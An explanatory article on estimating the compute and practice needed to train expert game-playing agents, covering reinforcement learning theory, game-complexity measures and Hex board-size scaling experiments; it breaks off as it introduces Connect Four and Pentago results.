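# Forecasting the compute and engineering effort needed for expert-level game-playing AI

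## What it costs to train a game-playing agent, and what makes a game hard

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, poker or the strategy video game StarCraft. Many of the strongest ones learn by practice, using a method called reinforcement learning, and over the past few decades such programs have matched or surpassed the best human players in backgammon, Go, poker and several video games. Training one has cost from a few thousand dollars to millions. A developer who picks a game that no program yet plays well would like to narrow that range in advance by estimating how much computation, how many practice games and how much staff time expert play will take.

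The computation in a training run is the product of a few factors. There is no obvious way to work out one of them, the number of practice games, from the rules of the game.

### How an agent learns from play

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment has a state, which in a board game is the position. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In chess, the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. Each pass through this loop is an environment step, or sample, and researchers count experience in these steps.

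The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state if play continues under the current policy. For noughts and crosses, a table with one entry per position could store either. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions, too many for a table, so developers use neural networks. These are functions with up to millions of adjustable numbers, which training changes until the outputs fit the results of practice. A trained network also gives usable outputs for positions that never came up in practice. Without this ability, learning a large game would take about as much computation as enumerating its positions.

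In self-play, an agent trains by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns two-player board games without human examples, combines self-play with search. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains why this combination is self-improving. The network plays better with search than without it, so the games it plays with search are good training data, and training on them improves the network, which makes the search stronger.

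Search can also run during a match. This test-time search adds compute to every move but none to training. Jones found that in the board game Hex, training compute and test-time compute could partly replace each other, so a training compute figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much search the agent is allowed during play. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) recommends that researchers state whether they used the reported resources for training or for play.

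### Measures of difficulty

The oldest measures of a game's difficulty are counts. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, defines one of these, state-space complexity, as the number of legal positions reachable from the start. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only 6,046 of these have either equal numbers of crosses and noughts or one extra cross, as the rules require. Removing positions in which somebody moved after the game was already won leaves 5,478.

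His other measure, game-tree complexity, counts the end points of a look-ahead tree just deep enough to establish the result of perfect play. A rough estimate is the average number of legal moves raised to the power of the average game length. For noughts and crosses, multiplying the number of empty squares at each turn gives 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880. This is far more than the number of positions, because many different move orders lead to the same position.

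The table gives Plaat's figures for positions and legal moves, with commonly quoted average game lengths. The figures for go-moku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board) come from Allis.

| Game | Positions | Legal moves per turn | Length (moves by both sides) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkers | 10¹⁸ | 3 | 70 |
| Backgammon | 10²⁰ | 250 | 55 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10 | 58 |
| Chess | 10⁴⁷ | 35 | 70 |
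| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 92 | 115 |
| Go-moku | up to 10¹⁰⁵ | over 200 | 30 |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | 250 | 211 |

Go-moku has far more positions than chess, yet Allis worked out the result of perfect play in 1992 with 11.9 days of processor time on the workstations of the day. His program was able to ignore all but the ten most promising moves for the first player at each turn, because most of the 200 or so legal moves have nothing to do with the fight at the centre of the board, and a player who builds a threat forces the reply. Position counts can also be unreliable. For no-limit Texas hold'em, Plaat cites estimates that range from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁶¹.

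Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded in *Games Solved* that the number of positions matters less for solving a game than its decision complexity, the size of the smallest tree that proves the result. They were writing about exhaustive proof, and a learning agent visits only a small fraction of the positions, so there is even less reason to expect the resources it needs to depend on how many there are.

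Other properties of a game, such as hidden information, can't be reduced to a count. During the bidding, a bridge player sees her own hand but not the other 39 cards. In games like this, as Allis notes, the best play may be a mixed strategy, which picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. A poker player who bets only on strong hands soon reveals when she has one, so an agent has to learn how often to bluff as well as which bets are sensible. Plaat puts games with simultaneous moves in the same class, since each player must choose without knowing what the others have chosen.

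The number of players changes what counts as good play. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. With three or more sides, players may collude, and a policy that wins against one set of opponents can lose against another. In team games, partners must also coordinate, and a team's win does not show which member earned it.

That last problem also arises over time in a single player's game. The horizon length is the number of steps between an action and the rewards that show whether it was good. In chess the official reward comes at the end, but losing a queen strongly suggests a mistake long before then. Go has fewer such early signs. A stone can influence play until the last move, and nobody has found a simple, fast way to score an unfinished game by hand.

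### The arithmetic of a training run

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks such figures, one use of a network (a forward pass) takes roughly two FLOP per connection. Learning from an example takes a further backward pass at about twice that cost, so each example costs three forward passes in all. Self-play adds the cost of producing the examples:

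training compute ≈ G × L × N × (s + 3r)

Here G is the number of practice games, L is the number of steps per game (counting every player's moves), and N is the FLOP in one forward pass. Choosing a move takes s forward passes (one without search, many with it), and learning reuses each step r times.

An invented two-player board game can illustrate the calculation. Each game has 100 steps, with 50 legal moves at each step, and we assume that expert play takes 10 million practice games, or 10⁹ steps. The network has 5 million connections, so one forward pass takes N = 10⁷ FLOP. Each step needs 100 forward passes to search 100 positions, and learning from the step once takes as much compute as 3 more. The total is 10⁹ steps at 103 forward passes each, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Large projects often state compute in petaFLOP/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and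 this run takes 0.012 petaFLOP/s-days. An Nvidia V100 would finish it in under eight hours at 30% of its rated speed, the percentage Epoch AI assumes in its own worked example.

Playing and searching account for 97% of that total, so an estimate based only on the standard formula for learning, three forward passes per example, would be too low by a factor of 34.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the game program itself. The search has to run the rules once for every position it examines, or 10¹¹ times in this example. At 100,000 positions a second, one processor needs twelve days, so the developer would have to run about 37 copies in parallel to keep up with the single V100. Jones chose Hex partly because its rules are easy to write as a fast parallel program for a graphics chip, while chess and Go have accumulated special rules that make the code complicated and prone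 to bugs.

If the game is twice as long, at 200 steps, L doubles, and so do the training compute and the work of the game program if nothing else changes. But the number of games might change too. Training would have to use a single win or loss to tell good decisions from bad among 200 instead of 100, which could take more games. If G also doubles, both totals are four times the original. On the other hand, each game supplies twice as many positions to learn from. If the number of positions is what limits training, half as many games might be enough, and both totals would stay the same.

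Doubling the action space instead, from 50 legal moves to 100, requires almost no extra compute in itself. The network needs an output for each move. If its last layer connects 500 units to those outputs, that layer grows from 25,000 connections to 50,000, which is half a percent of the network. The search might need to grow too, because 100 positions allow two visits to each of 50 moves but only one to each of 100. Restoring the second visit means s = 200 and nearly doubles the compute. G might also rise, because an agent that starts out moving at random tries any given move half as often. But if most of the new moves are irrelevant, like those in the far corners of a go-moku board, the network may learn to ignore them early on, and the extra compute would be small.

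The game tree starts at 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰. Doubling the game's length increases it to about 10³⁴⁰, and doubling the number of legal moves per turn increases it to 10²⁰⁰. Training cost rises far less, by half a percent or by a factor of two or four. Tree size is therefore a poor guide to training cost, and the forecast depends on how G, and to a lesser degree N and s, change for a harder game. Only experiments and records of past projects can show how they change.

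### Expert, superhuman and perfect play

The number of games needed also depends on how good the agent has to be. Researchers usually measure playing strength with Elo ratings, in which the rating gap between two players predicts their results. On the usual chess scale, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91.

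Plaat puts a chess beginner at an Elo rating of about 800, a mid-level player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. An agent rated 2400 is therefore an expert by any ordinary standard, but it would score only about 9% against the best humans, who have rated above 2800. Elo predicts results only from rating differences, so ratings from matches among programs can't be compared with human ratings until some of those programs play rated humans. Elo also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which is completely false in rock-paper-scissors and may be partly false in other games.

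Expert level means strength comparable to strong human specialists, and a claim of it should name those specialists. Superhuman level means reliably beating the best players under stated conditions. The evidence for that reliability is the match record, and famous matches tend to be short. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, 4–1 in March 2016. A player as strong as its opponent would win at least four games out of five 19% of the time, so the score alone didn't rule out luck. AlphaGo's win over the champion Ke Jie in 2017 removed most of that doubt.

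Perfect play is a much more demanding target, because no opponent can improve on it. *2023 ACG Solution Methods* (2023), a talk on solved games, distinguishes grades of it that go back to Allis. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the winner is known but a winning method is not, weakly solved when a method is known from the starting position, and strongly solved when one is known from every legal position. Programs can become superhuman long before a game is solved in any of these senses. In 1994 Allis listed Othello programs as stronger than the human world champion, although the game was still unsolved. Exhaustive calculation showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play on both sides, but Plaat notes that the proof took months of computer time for a game of only 10¹⁸ positions.

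### The final run and the whole project

Published compute figures nearly always describe the final training run, and they are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives its figures 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3 either way when developers report the details, 10 when the estimate uses uncertain assumptions, and 31 when it is based on little more than plausible ranges.

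The gap between the final run and the whole project can be just as large. Epoch AI advises against counting the trial runs in which developers tweak a system, partly because developers seldom report them. Allis's earlier figure of 11.9 days for go-moku also leaves out the test runs that exposed bugs, as well as jobs still running at eight in the morning, when daytime users needed the workstations back.

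Most evidence on how far total development compute exceeds the final training run comes from outside games. For the largest AI models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the total is between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The ratio can be much higher for smaller projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) used the logs from Moshi, a generative AI model, to show that the final training took less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning took 71%. In *IADR* (2026), a paper on neural networks for a physics problem, the listed training runs add up to about 284 GPU-hours, while the whole project used more than 2,900. A plausible reason for the spread is that developers repeat small runs many times and large ones rarely, but these three cases are very different from one another and none involves a game.

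For the invented board game, the estimate ranges from a bit over nine hours on one chip, at a ratio of 1.2, to about eight days at the Moshi ratio of 25 or more. The formula leaves out staff time. Allis's go-moku program had almost 20,000 lines of code, half of them for the user interface, and he had to write a separate program to check the finished solution. The checker found database entries missing after computer crashes and an error in the code that decided which replies the search could skip.

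## What learning theory says about long games, many actions and many players

Theorists have tried to derive G, the number of practice games, from a short description of the problem. They prove upper and lower bounds on G. An upper bound shows that a particular method never needs more than a given amount of practice on problems of a given size. A lower bound shows that for at least one problem of that size, no method can succeed with less. When the two bounds match, they establish how much practice the worst case needs, but the worst case may be very different from the game a developer has in mind.

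### The standard bound

The usual setting has S states, A actions in each state and games of L steps. (L is written H in the papers and called the horizon. In a game with no reward before the end, it is also the horizon length of the first move.) Any opponent plays a fixed strategy, so the agent can treat its replies as part of the environment, and L counts only the agent's own moves. The agent fills in a table with an entry for each pair of state and action, and learning one entry gives it no information about the others.

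*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) analyses an optimistic method for choosing actions. The agent estimates the value of each action in each state from past results, then adds a bonus that shrinks the more often it has taken that action in that state. It takes the action with the highest total. If the action turns out well, the agent gains reward, and if not, it gains data that lower the estimate.

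They measure progress by regret, the total reward lost over all practice games compared with the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and rules that stay the same throughout, they prove that the regret after G games is at most about L × √(S × A × G), leaving out constants and logarithms. Dividing by G gives the average loss per game. Setting that equal to ε, the loss we are willing to accept, and solving for G gives

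G ≈ L² × S × A / ε²

Suppose a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Then ε = 0.1 means that the agent's average score is within 0.1 of the best possible against that opponent. Doubling the number of states or actions doubles the number of games needed. Halving ε quadruples it. Doubling the length of the game also quadruples it, and since each game is then twice as long, the number of environment steps rises eightfold. Both numbers still grow far more slowly than the game tree, which has A^L branches.

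The rules may also change during a game, as in a video game whose later levels behave differently. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower bound for this case that works out at L³ × S × A / ε² games, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by eight. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a bound of this form comes from having to estimate S × A × L separate quantities, each to an accuracy of ε/L. Doubling the accuracy of an average takes four times the data, so each quantity needs about L²/ε² samples. Jin and colleagues also showed that Q-learning, a simpler method that stores values but no model of the rules, comes within a factor of L of the lower bound if it uses an optimism bonus.

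For noughts and crosses, with 5,478 positions, nine actions and at most five moves for the agent, the first formula gives about 120 million games at ε = 0.1. That is over 300 times the 362,880 ways of filling the board. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the simple form of the bound holds only after L³ × S³ × A steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁴.

### The combination lock

These results require the bonus for untried actions. The most common algorithms in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) don't have one and instead explore by acting at random some of the time.

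The standard bad case for random exploration is an environment called the combination lock, which Jin and colleagues describe in an appendix. At each position of the lock, one action moves the agent forward and any other action makes the attempt fail. The only reward comes after the agent gets every position right. Until then every entry in its table stays at zero, so the agent learns nothing from its failures and keeps choosing at random. With n positions and A actions at each position, a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/Aⁿ, so the first success takes Aⁿ attempts on average.

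| Lock | Average attempts at random | Steps at random | Steps with directed exploration, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 positions, 2 actions | 1,024 | 10,240 | 240 |
| 20 positions, 2 actions | 1,048,576 | 21 million | 880 |
| 10 positions, 10 actions | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 1,200 |
| 20 positions, 10 actions | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 4,400 |

The last column uses a bound of S × A × L steps, which *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) quotes for an optimistic method in environments without chance. A 20-position lock has only 22 states, including "open" and "jammed". An agent that remembers which action jammed the lock never has to repeat it.

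This shortcut works because the lock has few states. If every sequence of actions leads to a different position, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any method must, in the worst case, try about half of the A^L sequences.

Hints make the problem easy again. Suppose the 20-position lock with two actions clicks whenever the agent gets a position right. Each wrong guess now identifies the right one, so the agent needs at most 21 attempts instead of about a million. Most real games give fewer hints than this lock but more than one that never clicks. In chess, losing a queen is a fairly clear hint that a player has gone wrong. Developers can also add hints through reward shaping, which gives the agent extra hand-designed rewards during play.

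### Whether length itself is costly

A longer lock is harder to guess, but it also has more states. Theorists have disagreed about whether length itself makes learning harder when the numbers of states (S) and actions (A) are fixed.

Comparing games of different lengths requires a common scale. If every step can earn a point, a game twice as long has twice the maximum score, and the same ε becomes a stricter target. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal therefore proposed in 2018 to scale the rewards so that the total for a whole game is at most 1. They conjectured that the number of games needed would still have to grow in proportion to length. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). In their analysis, the number of games grows roughly with the cube of the logarithm of L. Going from 100 steps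 to 200 raises the number of games by about half, whereas under the formula of Azar and colleagues it would quadruple.

The proof depends on reusing experience. If the rules are the same at every step, a record of what happened after some action in some state is useful whenever that state comes up again. Wang and colleagues store these records and string them together to simulate games under policies the agent has never used. Longer games supply more records, which partly offsets the added difficulty of learning them.

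Later work removed the logarithm too. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did so with a bound exponential in the number of states, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) reduced the bound to a polynomial. Most recently, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that regret can be held to at most about √(S × A × G) + S⁸ × A³. The first term is the same as for a series of unconnected one-step decisions.

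The table gives these results on the common scale, where the total reward per game is at most 1. This rescaling reduces the L³ for changing rules to L.

| Setting | Games needed (main term) | Games if L doubles | Steps if L doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rules at every step, method of Azar and colleagues | L² × S × A / ε² | × 4 | × 8 |
| Same rules at every step, method of Zhou and colleagues | S × A / ε² | × 1 | × 2 |
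| Rules that change with the step, lower bound | L × S × A / ε² | × 2 | × 4 |

So the claim that long tasks are no harder applies only to the number of games. If each game is twice as long, the total number of steps still doubles. A board game meets the condition on rewards, since wins, draws and losses can score 1, ½ and 0.

The other conditions are more of a problem. In self-play the opponent is learning too, so the environment changes from one game to the next. The theorems also hold S fixed while L grows, which is impossible in many board games. Each move in Hex adds a stone, so a position with ten stones occurs only after ten moves, and a record from that point is no use later in the same game. A longer game of Hex usually means a bigger board, with far more positions.

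The second term in the bound of Zhou and colleagues includes S⁸ × A³, which is about 6 × 10³² for noughts and crosses. The theorem guarantees nothing until the agent has played more games than that. The computing time of Wang and colleagues' method is exponential in S and A.

I think these results rule out a general law that long games must need more practice games, but they don't show that any particular long game will need few. Commonly used deep learning methods have no such law either. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey about training language models, notes that the noise in one common type of update depends on several things besides length, so no single multiplier fits every long task.

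### The effective horizon

It would help to know how close a given game is to a silent lock. The measure that Laidlaw and colleagues propose starts from a very simple agent. At each step it tries every sequence of k actions, plays on at random to the end of the game m times after each sequence, and averages the scores. Then it commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. There are A^k sequences, each playout takes up to L steps, and the agent has L choices to make, so the whole procedure takes

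L² × A^k × m = L² × A^E steps, where E = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest E that gives this agent at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

For the silent lock, E is about L, because random playouts succeed only slightly more often after the right first action, and detecting the difference takes an enormous number of them. If every correct action scores a point, E drops to roughly 1 + log_A(L), even if the game awards all the points in one sum at the end. On this measure, a game's difficulty depends on how much a good move raises the average score when the agent plays badly afterwards, so delay alone doesn't make a game hard.

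Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that E is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions in this version. That gives an estimate of about 180 million training steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵. PPO and DQN, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, both solved it in under 1.5 million. The new estimate is still over 100 times too high, but the worst-case estimate is too high by about 19 orders of magnitude.

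Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure more widely on 155 environments from Atari games, the Procgen collection of game levels and simple grid worlds. They shortened some of the environments and listed every reachable state in each, up to tens of millions per environment. They then ran PPO and DQN for five million steps on each. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. The table compares several ways of predicting these results, with PPO first and DQN second.

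| Predictor | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical error (factor) | Correct on success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case, L × A^L / 2 | 0.24, 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰, 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 63%, 76% |
| Directed exploration, S × A × L | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 67%, 77% |
| Effective horizon, L² × A^E | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 86%, 86% |
| Result of the other algorithm | 0.77, 0.77 | 2.3, 2.3 | 85%, 99% |

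Always predicting success would have been right for 61% of the environments with PPO and 75% with DQN, so the worst-case formula adds almost nothing. The effective horizon does clearly better, although Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off between success and failure that worked best on these same environments. It ranks the environments by difficulty for one algorithm about as well as the other algorithm's results do. It is much weaker at estimating the actual number of steps, where it is typically off by a factor of 31 or 67.

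The measure also predicted less well how much reward shaping would help. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, its predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

All of these environments have one player and no chance events. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added chance by making each environment repeat the previous action 25% of the time. They also replaced the simple agent's separate averages with a neural network, which can generalize from one state to another. This agent solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. That is good evidence that the idea holds with some randomness, but neither paper tests it against an opponent who is also learning.

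### Teams

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. If each of n players has A actions, a controller that chooses for all of them has Aⁿ joint actions. With ten actions each, two players have 100 joint actions, five have 100,000, and ten have 10 billion. A table of values for every joint action in every state quickly becomes impossible to fill as players are added.

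*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids such a table by letting each player learn alone. A player stores one value per state, which is how well things usually go from there, and probabilities for only its own actions. It adjusts these probabilities with a rule that does nearly as well as the best fixed choice however the payoffs shift, so it can cope with other players who are changing too. The number of games needed is then about L⁵ × S × A / ε², which doesn't include the number of players. Here A is the largest number of actions that any single player has.

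The drawback of Jin and colleagues' bound is its higher power of L. For two opponents with 50 actions each and games of 100 steps, it is 200 times larger than the best earlier bound they cite, L³ × S × A² / ε². But with ten players and ten actions each, their bound is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of at least ten million. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several variants of V-learning with similar bounds, and an extension from tables to function approximation, the family of methods that includes neural networks.

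In a two-player zero-sum game, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In games with more players, or with goals that only partly conflict, finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general, and V-learning instead finds a weaker kind of equilibrium in which players may coordinate through shared random signals.

An equilibrium may not be good enough for a team. Suppose two teammates score 1 if both attack, 0.2 if both hold back and 0 if they do different things. Holding back together is an equilibrium, because attacking alone would lower the score to 0, but the team scores only a fifth of what it would if both attacked.

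Jin and colleagues assume that every player sees the full state, but teammates in many games, such as bridge, do not. A player who sees only part of the state has to base each action on everything she has seen so far. Suppose she chooses between two actions at each move, moves once before seeing anything, and makes one yes-or-no observation before each later move. With three moves there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations to plan for, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible plans per player and 16,384 for a pair. With ten moves there are 1,023 situations and about 10³⁰⁸ plans per player.

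A standard result in complexity theory shows that finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete even for two players. So even a method that avoids searching through all these plans can't run in polynomial time in the worst case. The problem is hard because a good action for one player depends on what her partner will do, and the partner acts on information that the first player doesn't have.

### From bounds to FLOP

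For chess, with its 10⁴⁷ positions and 35 legal moves, even the most favourable main term, S × A / ε², gives 3.5 × 10⁵⁰ games for ε = 0.1, far more than any computer could play. Programs still beat the best humans, mostly because neural networks generalise between positions, while the theorems on tables assume no such generalisation. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether agents can also apply what they learn on short tasks to long ones. An agent that could do this would not need to learn a long game from scratch.

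We also left out constants and logarithms, which are large. In the theorem of Azar and colleagues, they multiply the 120 million games for noughts and crosses by more than a million. Even a full count of games would supply only G in the formula for training compute, not the network size or the amount of search. Expert-level play is also a different target from perfect play, and the two can be far apart.

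The effective horizon comes closer to a usable forecast. The previous section's invented board game has 100 steps and 50 legal moves, and we assumed 10⁹ steps of practice. If the formula L² × A^E applied, that would correspond to an effective horizon of about 2.9. A developer who guessed 2.9 when the true value was 3.9 would underestimate the practice needed by a factor of 50, and the run would take 0.6 petaFLOP/s-days instead of 0.012. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a full table of the game's states, and anyone with such a table could compute the best moves directly, without training an agent.

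## Experiments on board size: Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Another way to forecast the compute a game needs is to measure it on a small version and extrapolate. Hex suits this well because its rules are the same on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to test whether the compute needed on small boards predicts the compute needed on larger ones.

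### Seven sizes of Hex

The experiment stops at 9×9, the largest board on which MoHex, an older Hex program, plays perfectly. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero on every board, so all the Elo ratings have a common reference point. For example, an agent rated −50 has an expected score of 43% against a perfect player on any board.

The agents used about 200 networks, from one layer with a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies of them during training and had each pair of copies play 1,024 matches. Each copy moved first in half of its matches, because the first player has an advantage in Hex. Human players usually offset this with the pie rule, which lets the second player swap sides after the opening move, but Jones left it out. The best agents matched MoHex over 128 games. Training took about 500 GPU-hours on RTX 2080 Ti cards, and the matches took about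 100 more.

For each board, Jones then worked out the compute frontier, which is the best rating that any of the networks reached with a given amount of training compute. All seven frontiers have roughly the same shape. Agents with very little training play no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of Elo points, until the agents reach perfect play. Jones fitted this pattern with five numbers:

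rising line = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

random play = 570 − 270 × b

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the number of cells along one side of the board. The predicted rating follows the rising line but can't fall below the rating of random play or go above zero.

With 10¹⁵ FLOP, the rising line gives a rating of 240 on a 7×7 board, which is treated as zero, the rating of perfect play. The same compute gives ratings of −190 on 8×8 and −620 on 9×9, which correspond to expected scores of 25% and 3% against a perfect player.

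To find the compute needed for perfect play, we set the rising line to zero, which gives log₁₀(C) = (430 × b + 4,400) / 510. Each step up in board size therefore multiplies the compute by 10^(430/510), or about 7. On the 9×9 board, perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Going from 9×9 to 10×10 increases the longest possible game and the number of opening moves by 23%, from 81 to 100. It also multiplies the number of possible arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty cells by 3¹⁹, or about a billion. So training compute again rises far more slowly than the number of positions, but much faster than the length of the game. Game length and the number of legal moves increase together in Hex, so the experiment can't show which of them causes the extra compute.

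Some of the extra compute probably went into larger networks. Jones limited runs to 2 × 10⁹ environment steps on the 9×9 board, only five times the limit of 4 × 10⁸ on the 3×3 board. But the largest networks had eight layers of 1,024 neurons on the 9×9 board, compared with four layers of two neurons on the 3×3 board. Jones chose these limits after preliminary runs, so they are only a rough guide to what each board needs.

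### Discrepancies in the published figures

Two other figures in the paper don't match the fitted numbers. Jones writes that with each increase in board size, the compute needed for any improvement over random play rises 4× and the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 Elo. The fitted numbers give about 2× (10^(160/510)) and 270 Elo instead.

The figures in the text also conflict with each other. If perfect play needs 7× as much compute on the next board and the first improvement needs 4× as much, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of 7/4. At about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, that widens the gap between random and perfect play by only 120 Elo.

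The fitted numbers are consistent with one another, so the forecasts below use them. They give a gap of 1,860 Elo on the 9×9 board. If the gap grew by 500 Elo at each of the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, it would be at least 3,000 Elo. The revised version of Jones's paper, published eight days after the first, has the same discrepancy.

The 7× factor follows from the fitted numbers, but it is sensitive to small errors in them. For example, if both slopes were 470 Elo instead of 430 and 510, the factor would be 10× per board size. The published code also has a known bug in a constant that the tree search uses. The bug probably affected the results, though nobody has said by how much.

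### From 9×9 to full-size boards

Jones tested the method by fitting the curve to only the smaller boards and using it to predict the frontiers on the larger ones. The error (the variance the prediction left unexplained) was small from the start and shrank exponentially as more small boards went into the fit.

This is good evidence that the method works a size or two ahead, but weaker evidence that it works over longer ranges. Jones chose this form of curve after trying several, so the test wasn't completely blind. Also, a trend needs at least two board sizes, so the longest forecast we can check against the data is from 3×3 and 4×4 to 9×9, five sizes ahead. A 19×19 board is ten sizes beyond 9×9.

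With that caution, we can extrapolate from the 9×9 board, where the fastest agent took about three hours on one graphics card to get within 50 Elo of perfect play. The forecasts below assume that the hours rise by the same factor as the FLOP. The last column gives the forecasts if the true factor is 10 instead of 7.

| Board | FLOP for perfect play | GPU-hours at 7× per size | GPU-hours at 10× per size |
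| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3 | 3 |
| 11×11 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 150 | 300 |
| 13×13 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 7,200 | 30,000 |
| 19×19 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

At 11×11 the two forecasts differ by a factor of two, which a developer could tolerate. By 19×19 they differ by a factor of 35, and even the lower figure is nearly 100,000 years on one card. The true factor per size might also change as the board grows, because each step adds more cells than the last, from 19 between 9×9 and 10×10 to 37 between 18×18 and 19×19.

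Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because there is no perfect player on the larger boards to compare with. They are also a poor guide to the compute needed to beat humans. Cazenave, Chen and colleagues report in *Polygames* (2020) that a Hex network they trained on a 13×13 board was immediately strong at 19×19. After some further training at the larger size, it beat Arek Kulczycki, then the top-ranked Hex player on the LittleGolem game server. They show only one such game and don't state the compute, so the result doesn't measure how much is needed, but they are very unlikely to have used anything close to 8 × 10⁸ GPU-hours. For comparison, *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts AlphaZero's training for 19×19 Go at roughly 1.5 million hours on Google's TPU chips.

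The network in *Polygames* worked on any board size because it applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole board and then pooled the results. Jones's agents started from random play on each board size. If an agent can carry over most of what it learned on a smaller board, the compute needed could grow by well under 7× with each increase in board size.

### Less training, more search

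All the ratings above are for agents that search 64 positions before each move. Jones also tried searches of between 1 and 512 positions on the 9×9 board, using networks from different stages of training. With ten times as much training compute, agents needed about a fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength, down to a single position. An agent that needs to search 512 positions would need to search about 34 with ten times as much training compute, and two or three with a hundred times as much.

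If the invented board game from earlier behaved like Hex, its developer could cut the training run from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and make up for it by searching 1,500 positions per move instead of 100. The extra search would use about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per match, assuming the agent makes 50 moves. The agent would have to play about 1.3 million matches to use up the compute saved in training, so training less and searching more needs much less compute for a single match against a champion.

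Jones was surprised at first that search could substitute for training so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might face. The substitution is limited because the benefit of more search levels off for any one network, and because real matches limit the time available for search.

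The same effect appears in other games. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, was much stronger with search than the same network was without it. The paper also lists later programs that improved with both training and search, including some for games with hidden information. It gives no exchange rate for them, so the figure of 15 applies only to small-board Hex.

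### Connect Four and Pentago

Hex results alone can't show whether agents improve at the same rate in other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they place a marble on a 6×6 board, aiming for five in a row, and then rotate one quarter of the board. A Pentago player can have up to 288 options per turn, about 40 times as many as in Connect Four, but Pentago games are shorter.

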